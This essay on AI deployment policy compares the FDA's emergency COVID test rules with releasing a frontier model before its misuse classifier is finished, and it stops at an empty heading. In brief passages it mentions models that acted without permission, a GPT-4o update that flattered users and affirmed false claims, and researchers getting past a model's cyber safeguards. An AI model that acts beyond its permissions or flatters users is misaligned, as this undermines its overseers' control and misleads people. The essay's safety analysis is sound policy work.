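The FDA loosened its rules on tests after a strict approach had gone badly wrong. It had expected a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to meet the country's early needs. For weeks this was the only authorised test, and many laboratories couldn't use it. The Office of Inspector General found that the FDA was slow to realise how little testing was going on, and that many laboratories didn't know they could apply to use their own tests. *Deadly Delay*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, questions whether the FDA had the legal power to require authorisation for laboratory testing services.

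On 29 February 2020 the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own COVID-19 diagnostic tests before authorisation, as long as they had validated them, notified the agency and applied for authorisation within 15 business days. This increased testing, but quality suffered. Of the seven laboratories that signed up in the first week, one later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with design or validation. When the FDA later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests, it found design or validation problems in 82.

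The rules for antibody tests were looser still. These tests look for signs of past infection in the blood and can't reliably show whether someone is infected now. On 16 March the FDA allowed companies to sell them without ever applying for authorisation, as long as they validated the tests themselves, notified the FDA and supplied certain information with the product.

Senior FDA officials Shah and Shuren explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that early tests could help researchers learn how far the virus had spread and whether people became immune. The policy was meant to confine the tests to laboratories with the right expertise. The FDA also had few reviewers to spare and wanted them to work on diagnostic tests, where a wrong answer seemed more dangerous.

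The number of antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, according to MD+DI, a trade publication. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval or said their tests could diagnose current infections. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, note that the FDA listed unreviewed tests on its website, which made them look more trustworthy than they were. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it wrongly believed would find active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity (the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative) of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%.

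Demand made the problem worse. Politicians talked about antibodies as a way to reopen the economy, and some governments considered "immunity passports" for people who tested positive. The FDA had treated the tests as research tools, but many buyers wanted permission to go back to normal life. A safeguard that relies on people using a product only as intended is weak when they have a strong reason to use it differently.

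#### The reversal and the evaluations

The FDA tightened its rules on 4 May, seven weeks after it had opened the market. It required commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within 10 business days and set minimum accuracy levels. A test should detect antibodies in at least 90% of people who have them and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who don't.

Even a test that met those levels could mislead people. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus, the test will correctly identify 45 of them. It will also give false positives to 5% of the other 950, or about 48 people, so more than half the positive results will be wrong. Many places had infection rates about this low in spring 2020.

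Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute had started evaluating the tests independently, using samples whose status it already knew, and the results were poor. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorisation requests for antibody tests evaluated by the institute lacked adequate performance data. The agency had also removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed on the market by November 2020. Not all 167 were necessarily inaccurate, because companies that chose not to apply for authorisation also had to stop distributing their tests.

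Evaluations elsewhere also found large differences in quality. In South Africa, *Operational characteristics of 30 lateral flow immunoassays* recommended only 4 of 30 rapid kits for approval. *Evaluation of Commercial Rapid Lateral Flow Tests* (Fischer, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) found that six rapid tests detected about 19% to 41% of infections in the first three days after symptoms began, but 80% to 96% after two weeks. The early figures are low partly because the body needs time to make antibodies. So some of these tests were useful if people took them at the right time, but buyers couldn't tell which ones.

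In 2021 two senior FDA officials admitted that the March policy had been flawed. "Knowing what we know now," they wrote, "we would not have permitted serology tests to be marketed" without FDA review. But the agency already knew when it set the policy that less review would probably mean worse tests.

The FDA had also lost a way to find out how inaccurate the tests were. An emergency use authorization (EUA) normally requires companies to report suspected false results, but tests without an EUA didn't carry that condition. The tests with the least evidence behind them therefore had the weakest reporting duties. Stopping sales didn't fully solve the problem, since West and colleagues found no recalls of inaccurate tests that people had already bought.

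#### The exception that outlasted the shortage

The FDA kept allowing some unreviewed diagnostic and antibody tests long after the early shortage. At the end of September 2021, 370 were still in use while awaiting review, according to *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. FDA officials told the GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of these tests grew. The agency didn't start phasing out the practice until November 2021, and it had no policy on when such an exception should begin or end.

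GAO told the FDA to write a policy on letting companies offer unapproved tests in a declared emergency. The agency published a draft in May 2024 and the final version, *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025), in September 2025, more than three years after GAO's report. It lists the factors the FDA intends to consider before allowing such tests. One factor, according to Akin Gump's *FDA's Latest on Emergency Diagnostics* (2025), is whether approved or authorised tests already meet the need. The guidance is an improvement, but it is non-binding, and we won't know whether the FDA will end its next exception any sooner until there is another emergency.

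### The AI tools of the pandemic

Researchers also built hundreds of AI models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Almost none were fit to use.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 of those met basic quality requirements. They judged none of the models in these studies ready for clinical use.

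Some of the flaws were simple. Several teams compared scans of adults with COVID-19 with scans of young children who didn't have it, so a model could score well by learning to tell adults from children. Others used public collections of images that somebody had assembled from older collections and renamed. The same image could then appear in both the training and test data, and a model that only recognised the image would seem to recognise the disease. Few teams tried their models on patients from a different hospital.

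Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed a wider range of models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and kept updating the review as new ones appeared. By the third update they had screened 37,421 titles and examined 232 models from 169 studies. They judged two promising enough for further testing. Nearly all the others had a high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy was probably overstated. Many teams had chosen unrepresentative comparison patients, left out people who were still in hospital when the study ended, or fitted the model too closely to a small set of cases.

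Most of these models probably never influenced a patient's treatment, so the reviews are better evidence about hurried development than about hurried deployment. But they suggest that a team's own results are unreliable in a crisis. Researchers who were trying to help and had no obvious reason to deceive anyone repeatedly reported impressive figures that, when outsiders checked, their methods didn't support.

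#### A score that hospitals used first and tested later

Many hospitals started using the Epic Deterioration Index for people with COVID-19 before anyone had published a study of how well it worked for those patients. Epic, which supplies hospitals' electronic records, had developed the score before the pandemic. It uses information such as age, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate how likely a patient is to get much worse.

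In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) later tested the deterioration index on 392 COVID-19 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. When they compared a patient who deteriorated with one who didn't, the index gave the first a higher score 79% of the time, which is moderately good. At one high cut-off, 74% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, but it flagged only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated.

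A hospital could therefore reasonably have used a high score as a reason to reassess a patient, but treating a score below that cut-off as a sign of safety would have been dangerous. Staff who used the index in the first weeks had no published figures showing this. Checking the index locally on a few hundred past patients would have been much quicker than a vaccine trial.

#### A tool with emergency authorisation

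In March 2021 the FDA gave an emergency use authorization (EUA) to Tiger Tech's COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that reads a person's pulse with light sensors. A machine-learning program checks the readings for patterns associated with the infection. In a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, the device flagged 68 of the 69 who were infected and correctly cleared 94.5% of the others.

The FDA allowed people to wear the armband only after a temperature check had found no fever, and the result could not count as a diagnosis. The second limit matters because, as with antibody tests, most of the pupils the armband flags in a school with few infections will be healthy. A proper test can then show which of them are infected. The armband did not have to be accurate enough for every purpose, because the FDA had ruled out the uses in which false alarms would do the most harm.

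### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

Supporters of flexible safety frameworks can cite the vaccines, and opponents can cite the antibody tests. Both comparisons have limits, but not all of those limits weaken the case for flexibility.

Some features of AI make an emergency release easier to control than it is in medicine. The FDA couldn't retrieve bad tests from people's homes, and it learned of many failures only when somebody reported them. A vaccine maker can't change a dose it has already given. But a developer that runs its own model can shut it down for everyone, read the logs, and correct a classifier overnight.

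The biggest institutional difference is that medicine has a regulator, the FDA, separate from the company selling the product. The FDA can demand more data or refuse authorization, and during the pandemic it could send a test to a government laboratory. A frontier developer in the hospital scenario would mostly judge its own safeguards. Its position would be closest to that of the antibody-test makers in March 2020, who validated their own products and notified the authorities. An outside regulator can also face pressure, as the arguments over the vaccine guidance show, but it doesn't lose sales by refusing a product.

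The results of an emergency AI deployment are also harder to measure than those of a vaccine trial, which counts infections in two similar groups of people. The hospitals could count the flaws the repair model fixed, but nobody could easily count the attacks an unfinished classifier failed to stop, particularly if the attackers hid what they were doing.

Medical statistics also work because the people in a trial are fairly similar to those who will get the product later. If none of 3,000 vaccinated people has a certain side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. They can't draw the same conclusion about a filter that withstands 3,000 attempts to get round it, because the next attacker may have studied the earlier failures and chosen a method that nobody tried. Once that method works, other people can copy it. Viruses change too, and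 the FDA revised its vaccine guidance twice in the first half of 2021, but viruses can't study a vaccine's weaknesses and plan around them as attackers can with a filter.

Lastly, most of the direct risk of a vaccine or drug falls on the person who takes it, who may also benefit and can refuse. This is less true of tests, because someone with a false positive antibody result might stop taking precautions and infect other people. It is even less true of a hacking tool. The hospitals could read a warning about the rough classifier and decide that the repairs were worth the risk, but if an attacker obtained the model and used it on a water company, the people who lost their water would have had no choice.

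## When is it better to deploy with a provisional safeguard than to wait?

People outside the hospitals would bear much of the risk of a hasty release, so the decision depends heavily on whether the developer could correct a mistake before it harmed them. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, engineers can improve some safeguards from day to day, but others are of little use if added late.

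### Safeguards that engineers can finish during use

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. The developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones, limit how many requests people make, filter answers or remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model.

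The list is meant for cases where testing has missed something, not as a way to release models early. But it also shows which safeguards can be changed quickly. A developer can add an attacker to a block list in minutes, and an improved classifier protects every user at once.

In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers make many more requests per hour. This makes long automated tasks practical, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. A similar limit could partly substitute for the unfinished classifier in the hospital scenario, because a slow attack needs several hundred steps, but it would also slow down long repairs.

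Another of their cases shows how an approved list can fail. A company can't patch its filters fast enough and considers limiting the model to approved customers. It shuts everyone out instead, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The hospitals would have this problem from the first day, since the attackers are already in their networks and may have staff passwords. The developer would be wise to give access to an outside response team, or to hospital staff working on clean machines.

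#### Too strict or too weak

An unfinished classifier can block too much or too little. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months.

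This is probably the best real example of a crude safeguard that engineers refined while customers used the model. But its mistakes were mostly false positives, so someone who asked about a blood test got an answer from a weaker model. No required protection was missing, which makes this closer to calibration than to concurrent design. The hospitals' rough classifier would instead let some slow attacks through.

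The developer might be able to copy Anthropic's approach by letting the model read a hospital's code and write repairs, but blocking it from writing working exploits or connecting to outside networks. It could relax these limits as the classifier improved. The hospitals would lose some useful help, because an exploit is often the clearest proof that a flaw is real, but the 20 days of missing work would then mainly inconvenience them.

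Fable 5 also shows how long it can take to close a gap. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's cyber safeguards, and put export controls on it three days after its launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, which blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Customers got the model back after 19 days, almost as long as the hospitals would have to wait. Anthropic finished the classifier before restoring access, so this was a case of waiting rather than deploying with a provisional safeguard.

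### Safeguards that have to come first

If thieves copy a model's weights on day 3, better security on day 20 won't undo the theft. The developer must therefore protect the weights before it does anything that makes theft easier, such as installing the model on a hospital's own computers.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has to happen even earlier, before the model exists, so a developer that skipped this step would have to train another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering is a promising protection for open-weight models, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied in *Deep Ignorance*, but it can't help engineers who have 20 days and a finished model.

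Refusal training is somewhere in between, because the developer of a hosted model can retrain it and replace the old version, but this takes longer than adjusting a filter. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them, so a new jailbreak may get the model to give them again.

For an open-weight release, every safeguard that matters has to be ready beforehand, because nobody can recall copies of the model once people have downloaded them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later fix works only if others choose to install it. Attackers won't install it, and they can also undo the model's safety training, as Bengio and colleagues note. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to set more cautious thresholds before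 release.

### Harm that remains after withdrawal

Sometimes a developer can undo most of the damage by restoring an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the update made it flatter users and agree with false statements. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving AI models, recounts that the company restored the previous version within days. Some people may have acted on the model's bad advice before then, but the rollback stopped it from giving more.

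A cyberattack leaves much more to repair. After Hugging Face discovered the July break-in, it closed the security holes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the exposed passwords and keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. If a criminal used the repair model for a similar attack, shutting the model down might prevent the next attack, but the victim would still have to do all this work.

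Withdrawing a model can also do harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, so few people had come to depend on either. Hospitals under attack might depend on a repair model almost immediately, so the developer would need a replacement ready from the first day.

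### A simple comparison

Suppose the developer can release the repair model now with the rough classifier, or wait T days for the finished one. Early access brings a benefit b each day and does a recoverable harm h each day. It also adds a probability p of an irreversible disaster, which would cause a loss L. Releasing now is better than waiting if:

T(b − h) > pL

The left side is people's total gain over the period minus the recoverable harm. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, which is the disaster's size multiplied by its added probability.

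The hospital example has to use invented numbers. One unit is the value of keeping one hospital running for a day. The wait is 20 days, the benefit is 10 units a day and the recoverable harm is 2 units a day. The disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, as much as closing 1,000 hospitals for 100 days.

Releasing the model now gains 20 × (10 − 2) = 160 units. The expected loss equals this gain when p, the added chance of disaster, is 160 ÷ 100,000, or 0.16% (about 1 in 625). If a general release adds a 0.5% chance of disaster, the expected loss is 500 units, so the developer should wait.

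A restricted release helps fewer hospitals, so its benefit might be 7 units a day. But vetted users would do less harm, perhaps 0.4 units a day, and the added chance of disaster might fall to 0.05%. Over 20 days, the gain is 20 × (7 − 0.4) = 132 units, which exceeds the expected loss of 50, so the developer should go ahead.

The restricted release passes because it gives up 30% of the benefit and removes 90% of the disaster risk. If vetting only halved the risk, to 0.25%, the expected loss would be 250 units and the restricted release would fail too. So the developer needs good evidence that its vetting works, especially since the attackers in this scenario may already have some of the vetted users' passwords.

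The same comparison applies to a model already in use, except that the alternative is to withdraw it for 20 days. If the hospitals have relied on the model for a year, they might lose 15 units a day without it. With the other restricted-release numbers unchanged, keeping it running with a rough fix would gain 292 units, so the developer could accept a higher risk than for a new release. Anthropic plans to use rough fixes for the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid. It will start putting "preliminary mitigations" in place as soon as it has confirmed how serious the jailbreak is.

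### What the formula leaves out

#### Nobody knows p

Measuring a disaster probability of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, would take thousands of emergency releases. No developer has made that many, so p has to be a judgement, and its most likely value can be misleading.

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the restricted release adds a 0.02% chance of disaster, but think there is a 10% chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is 2%. If they use the likelier figure, the expected loss is 20 units, well below the gain of 132, and the release passes. But the probability-weighted average of the two figures is 0.218%, which raises the expected loss to 218 units, well above the gain.

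#### People who did not consent

Under the formula, a gain for the hospitals can cancel out a loss for a water company's customers, who never agreed to the risk. One way to account for this is to give more weight to harm to outsiders. If all the harm in the restricted release falls on outsiders and counts double, the gain is 124 units and the expected loss is 100, so the release still passes. If the harm counts triple, the gain is 116 and the expected loss is 150, so it fails. The formula doesn't determine which weight is fair, and some people would say that no benefit to the hospitals could justify imposing a risk of disaster on others.

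#### Mistakes made in a hurry

The formula also assumes that the classifier will be ready on day 20 either way. But engineers who also have to support hundreds of hospital staff may take longer. If they take 40 days and the disaster risk builds up evenly, p doubles to 0.1%. The restricted release would still pass, but its margin would shrink from 82 units to 24.

Tired people also make more mistakes. An engineer could raise p by adding a new vulnerability while fixing an old one, and a hospital could reduce b by installing a faulty patch that shuts down its own equipment.

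#### The value of waiting to learn

When a choice can't be undone, it can be worth waiting even if the expected benefits of acting now are greater than the costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions about wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. If it builds now, what it learns later will be much less useful.

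The engineers who are unsure about p are in a similar position. Suppose a red team could find out in five days whether the true risk was 0.02% or 2%. If the risk was low, the hospitals would get the model for the remaining 15 days, for a gain of 99 units against an expected loss of 20. If it was high, the developer would wait for the finished classifier. On average, this plan is worth about 71 units, compared with minus 86 for releasing immediately and zero for waiting the full 20 days. The best of these options is therefore a short delay to answer a specific question.

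The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, points out that this value depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. Leaving the model unused for five days without testing it has no such value. What is learned must also justify the delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, accordingly separates the value of learning from the overall value of postponing a decision. In the example, the hospitals lose 33 units of help during the five days of testing.

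Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If a patient dies on day 4 because a hospital's systems are down, a better-informed decision on day 5 comes too late. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports short, useful delays more than waiting in general.

### The case for speed

Advocates of a quick release can say that the attacks are doing harm now, while the disaster may never happen. They can add that attackers may get similar help elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this possibility with a mathematical model of open-weight releases. If skilled attackers can steal, copy or buy a substitute faster than defenders can, withholding the model gives the attackers an advantage.

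Attackers may not have to wait long for an open-weight substitute. In July 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed models in hacking ability, according to estimates Commey cites from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. A 20-day delay would use up about a tenth to a sixth of the defenders' head start.

This is a good argument for helping defenders quickly, but a much weaker one for a general release. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute and would gain almost the full ability from a public release. A restricted release can help the hospitals without helping these attackers nearly as much.

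Early access also helps only if the hospitals can act on it. If their staff already have a month's worth of known flaws to repair, a model that finds more of them will protect few patients in the next 20 days. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers take three months to find a substitute. In that case, even a year's head start would succeed only about 11% of the time. The developer should ask how quickly the hospitals can install repairs before it assumes that b is 7.

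Commey doesn't claim to show which policy is best. Access controlled by the developer came out best in 7.7% of the simulated cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. Nobody has measured several of the most important inputs, including how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection.

### The case for waiting

Good safety engineering tries to remove a hazard before an accident happens. O'Brien, Ee and Williams accept this and treat corrections after release as a backup for when earlier safeguards fail. A developer that knowingly releases a model with a gap in its safeguards is already relying on that backup. If the rough classifier missed a slow attack on a water company, the analysts reading the logs might be the only people who could stop it. They would be busy, and an automated attack might finish before they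 noticed it.

The numbers are also easy to skew. The restricted release passes when p is 0.05% and fails when it is 0.15%, and no test run during a crisis could reliably distinguish the two. The people choosing the number may badly want to help, or to sell the model. A fixed rule that the classifier must be finished first avoids having to trust their estimate.

A fixed rule has the weakness that it stays the same however bad the crisis gets. If the attackers disabled ten times as many hospitals and the restricted release brought 70 units of benefit a day, the release would be worth making unless the added risk of disaster was above about 1.4%. A supporter of the rule could accept that it would do harm in such a case and still defend it, because developers will face many doubtful emergencies for each one this severe. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how often people would misjudge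 whether to make an exception, and there is very little evidence about this.

For a general release of a model this dangerous, the case for waiting seems clearly stronger. The developer would be accepting a risk on other people's behalf without being able to measure it or identify them. The choice is less clear for a restricted release, and may depend on what else the developer could do for the hospitals.

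### Alternatives to release

The developer could also help the hospitals while they wait, which the comparison so far leaves out. Its staff could run the model on the hospitals' software and send back the repairs, so nobody outside the company would need an account. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale. After Astra discovered two unknown flaws during a test, OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain the software.

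If the developer used the model in-house, hospitals might have to share confidential code or give the developer access to systems that hold patients' records, and the developer's staff could help only a limited number of hospitals at once. The model could also act without permission, as OpenAI's models did in July, so the isolation and monitoring would have to be ready before the work began.

The hospitals could also use an older model already approved through the normal process. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. At least for that task, a customer would have lost little by using an older model. The hospitals should try one before anyone concludes they need the unreleased model.

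If hosted models refuse to help, defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did in July. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken it days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left its systems. The company recommends vetting such a model and having it ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

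The table compares four options for the hospitals. The numbers for the last two are also invented.

| Option | Benefit per day | Recoverable harm per day | Added chance of disaster | Gain over 20 days | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release now | 10 | 2 | 0.5% | 160 | 500 | −340 |
| Restricted release now | 7 | 0.4 | 0.05% | 132 | 50 | +82 |
| In-house use for the hospitals | 5 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 98 | 10 | +88 |
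| Older approved model | 3 | 0 | 0% | 60 | 0 | +60 |

In-house use comes out slightly ahead of the restricted release, although it helps fewer hospitals. The numbers are invented, so the small difference means little, but it shows that a release can pass the formula without being the best choice. The developer could also combine the options by offering every hospital the older model on the first day while its own staff used the new one on the worst-hit systems. It would then have to justify an early release by the help it added beyond this combination.

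Much of this is easier to arrange before a crisis. Commey suggests that developers set up an emergency mode for identified responders, with permission tied to a specific incident, isolated workspaces, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and a review afterwards. Developers would also test in advance whether someone with a stolen password could get in. With this system ready, the hospitals could get help from an approved model on the first day, and the engineers could finish the new model's classifier before releasing the model.

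## Can an emergency exception be written so that it is not abused?

A developer writes its safety framework before an emergency, but may have to apply it when hundreds of hospitals are asking for help. By then, even the people who wrote a rule may think it was a mistake. Economists have studied the same problem in governments for about fifty years, and some of their findings apply to AI developers.

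### Why a good rule looks wrong later

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with houses on a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once families live on the flood plain, protecting them is the better choice, and builders expect this. They build the houses, and the government pays for the defences. By doing what seemed best at each step, the government ends up with the result it wanted to avoid.

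A promise to finish the hospital model's classifier before release can fail in the same way. If managers expect the company to release the model in a crisis anyway, they have less reason to finish the classifier early and may move the engineers to something customers will pay for. An exception can therefore help create the emergencies it is meant for. When the attacks come, the classifier is still 20 days from completion, and releasing the model without it looks humane.

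Never making exceptions also has a drawback, which Susanne Lohmann examined in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government is tempted to let inflation rise for a short-term gain, so it hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This deals with the temptation, but the banker will do too little about unemployment after a severe shock. Lohmann's solution is an escape clause that lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. After a small shock, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the public can rely on the banker's policy. After a very large shock it would be worth it, and because the banker knows this, he gives the government just enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled.

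The penalty for using an emergency exception has to be high enough to deter routine use but low enough that the exception is still used in a disaster. This works in Lohmann's model because the government gains most from overruling the central banker when the shock is worst. A developer's gain from releasing a model early may have little to do with how badly the public needs it. Matching a rival's launch could be worth more to the company than helping hospitals, and a penalty high enough to deter an early release to match a rival would then also deter one to help hospitals. An AI exception therefore needs some test besides the penalty, and it should probably remove the commercial gain, for example by making the developer supply the model at cost.

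### Does breaking a framework cost a developer anything?

METR's 2023 proposal for policies of this kind included an escape clause for careful companies whose rivals were rushing ahead. A company using it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its continued scaling was no longer safe. Few executives would make that admission lightly. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires a public acknowledgement, but not an admission that anything is unsafe.

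A company can avoid a safeguard more easily by rewriting its framework than by abusing an emergency exception. The largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic still ranked first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. A company loses little in such a ranking by loosening its rules if its competitors loosen theirs too.

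Reviewers quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) complained that a "moving goalpost" had weakened safety frameworks generally. The index also found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say things about safety that don't match how their companies behave, so their stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what the companies will do. If the public comes to see the commitments as unreliable, companies will lose even less by breaking them, because nobody will have relied on them.

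California law penalizes developers that violate their published frameworks. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, said that companies that publish very specific commitments and then miss them could also face claims of misleading advertising. She gave this as one reason companies publish so little about their emergency plans. Because these legal risks fall mainly on companies that make specific promises, an exception would work better if a law or an industry agreement required every developer to adopt the same terms.

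### Most declared emergencies could be false

Even when applied honestly, a test for using the exception will pass many false emergencies if real ones are rare. Suppose that 2% of release decisions are real emergencies, and that the test passes 90% of these and 10% of ordinary cases. Out of 1,000 decisions, it would pass 18 of the 20 real emergencies and 98 of the 980 ordinary cases, so only about 16% of the 116 declared emergencies would be real. If the test passed just 1% of ordinary cases, that share would rise to about 65%.

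In the hospital comparison's invented numbers, a restricted release in a real emergency was worth 82 units more to the public than waiting. In an ordinary case, it would bring the same risks without helping any hospitals, for a loss of 58 units, ignoring the ordinary value of getting a product sooner. The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions.

| Test | Real emergencies passed | Ordinary cases passed | Share that are real | Balance in units |
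|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, passes 10% of ordinary cases | 18 | 98 | 16% | −4,208 |
| Catches 100%, passes 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% | −4,044 |
| Catches 90%, passes 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | +908 |
| Catches 70%, passes 1% | 14 | 9.8 | 59% | +580 |

Catching every real emergency hardly helps if the test still lets through too many ordinary cases. A strict test does much better, even if it misses nearly a third of real emergencies. If the test catches 90% of real emergencies, the exception does more harm than good once the test also passes more than about 2.6% of ordinary cases.

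These rates would also change, because staff who want a release would learn which arguments succeed and describe ordinary cases in those terms. Nobody would have much data for detecting this, because a developer that makes 20 such decisions a year would face a real emergency only about once every two and a half years.

### The dispute over fixed commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of its fixed requirements with public goals and risk reports, and people who had supported the original policy disagreed about the change.

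Defenders of the change say the old rules had begun to have unintended effects. Many people understood the rules to require Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed thieves once its models reached the higher thresholds, which the company thought might happen within about two years. Defenders believe no developer could have built such protection in that time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. They also say the rules made honest assessment harder, because staff knew that declaring a model over a threshold could force the company to stop, which put them under pressure to find that it was below.

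A different requirement, to make the classifiers for biological weapons robust to jailbreaks, had worked well. It was hard but possible to meet, and the policy gave a shared public goal to the many teams that had to cooperate despite having other priorities. Defenders conclude that goals should be ambitious but achievable, and that embarrassment over missing one will motivate people nearly as well as the threat of a halt. They also doubt that an escape clause would alarm anyone. There may be a long period when a developer can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince outsiders that it is dangerous. If the developer used the clause then, other companies might learn only that they could drop a promise when it became inconvenient.

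Critics reply that a promise matters only when keeping it is inconvenient. They recall Anthropic employees describing the policy as a way for the company to bind itself in advance, and say that some people chose jobs partly on that understanding. If Anthropic's leaders can remove a condition for pausing once it becomes inconvenient, the critics argue, then a pause always depended on whether the leaders wanted one. Some add that those leaders stand to make a great deal of money if the company doesn't pause. Defenders answer that the revision took about a year of work and was not made on impulse, but a slow internal process still doesn't give anyone outside the company a check on the decision.

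The critics seem right about what a promise is, and the defenders are probably right that some of the old requirements were impossible to meet. But the pressure to find models safe is at least as good a reason to have someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold as it is to remove the consequences of crossing it. And the argument about impossible requirements doesn't apply to the hospitals' classifier, which is 20 days away. Both sides have reason to keep a rule that requires something engineers know how to build within weeks.

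### Rules without a safety culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in an essay for The Atlantic that the problem goes deeper than rules or laws. According to excerpts in a commentary by thezvi, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to add layers of protection so that one human mistake couldn't lead to a disaster.

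Robinson's complaint applies directly to concurrent design. He traced OpenAI's approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He argued that releasing systems, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes some failures inevitable, and that their consequences could grow as models become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Its two pauses that summer and autumn support the claim that it pauses when needed, but the break-in that led to the first pause is evidence against the claim that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage.

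Other people who had worked at OpenAI disagreed about the practice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to popularise it. As thezvi records, he still accepted that some things can be learned only from experience, but he opposed shipping a product with flaws the company already knew about when this sped up the release but not the learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the practice a massive success, and said that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned that from releasing it step by step.

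Brundage's distinction is a useful test for an exception. The rough classifier has a known flaw. If the engineers already know how to fix it, they don't need hospitals to discover it, and only the attacks could justify an early release.

Culture is hard to write into a clause. thezvi concludes that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, but still wants rules and laws as well as a better culture. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. An exception can at least give outsiders a part in the decision and spare an employee who objects from having to overrule the chief executive alone.

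#### How an exception becomes normal

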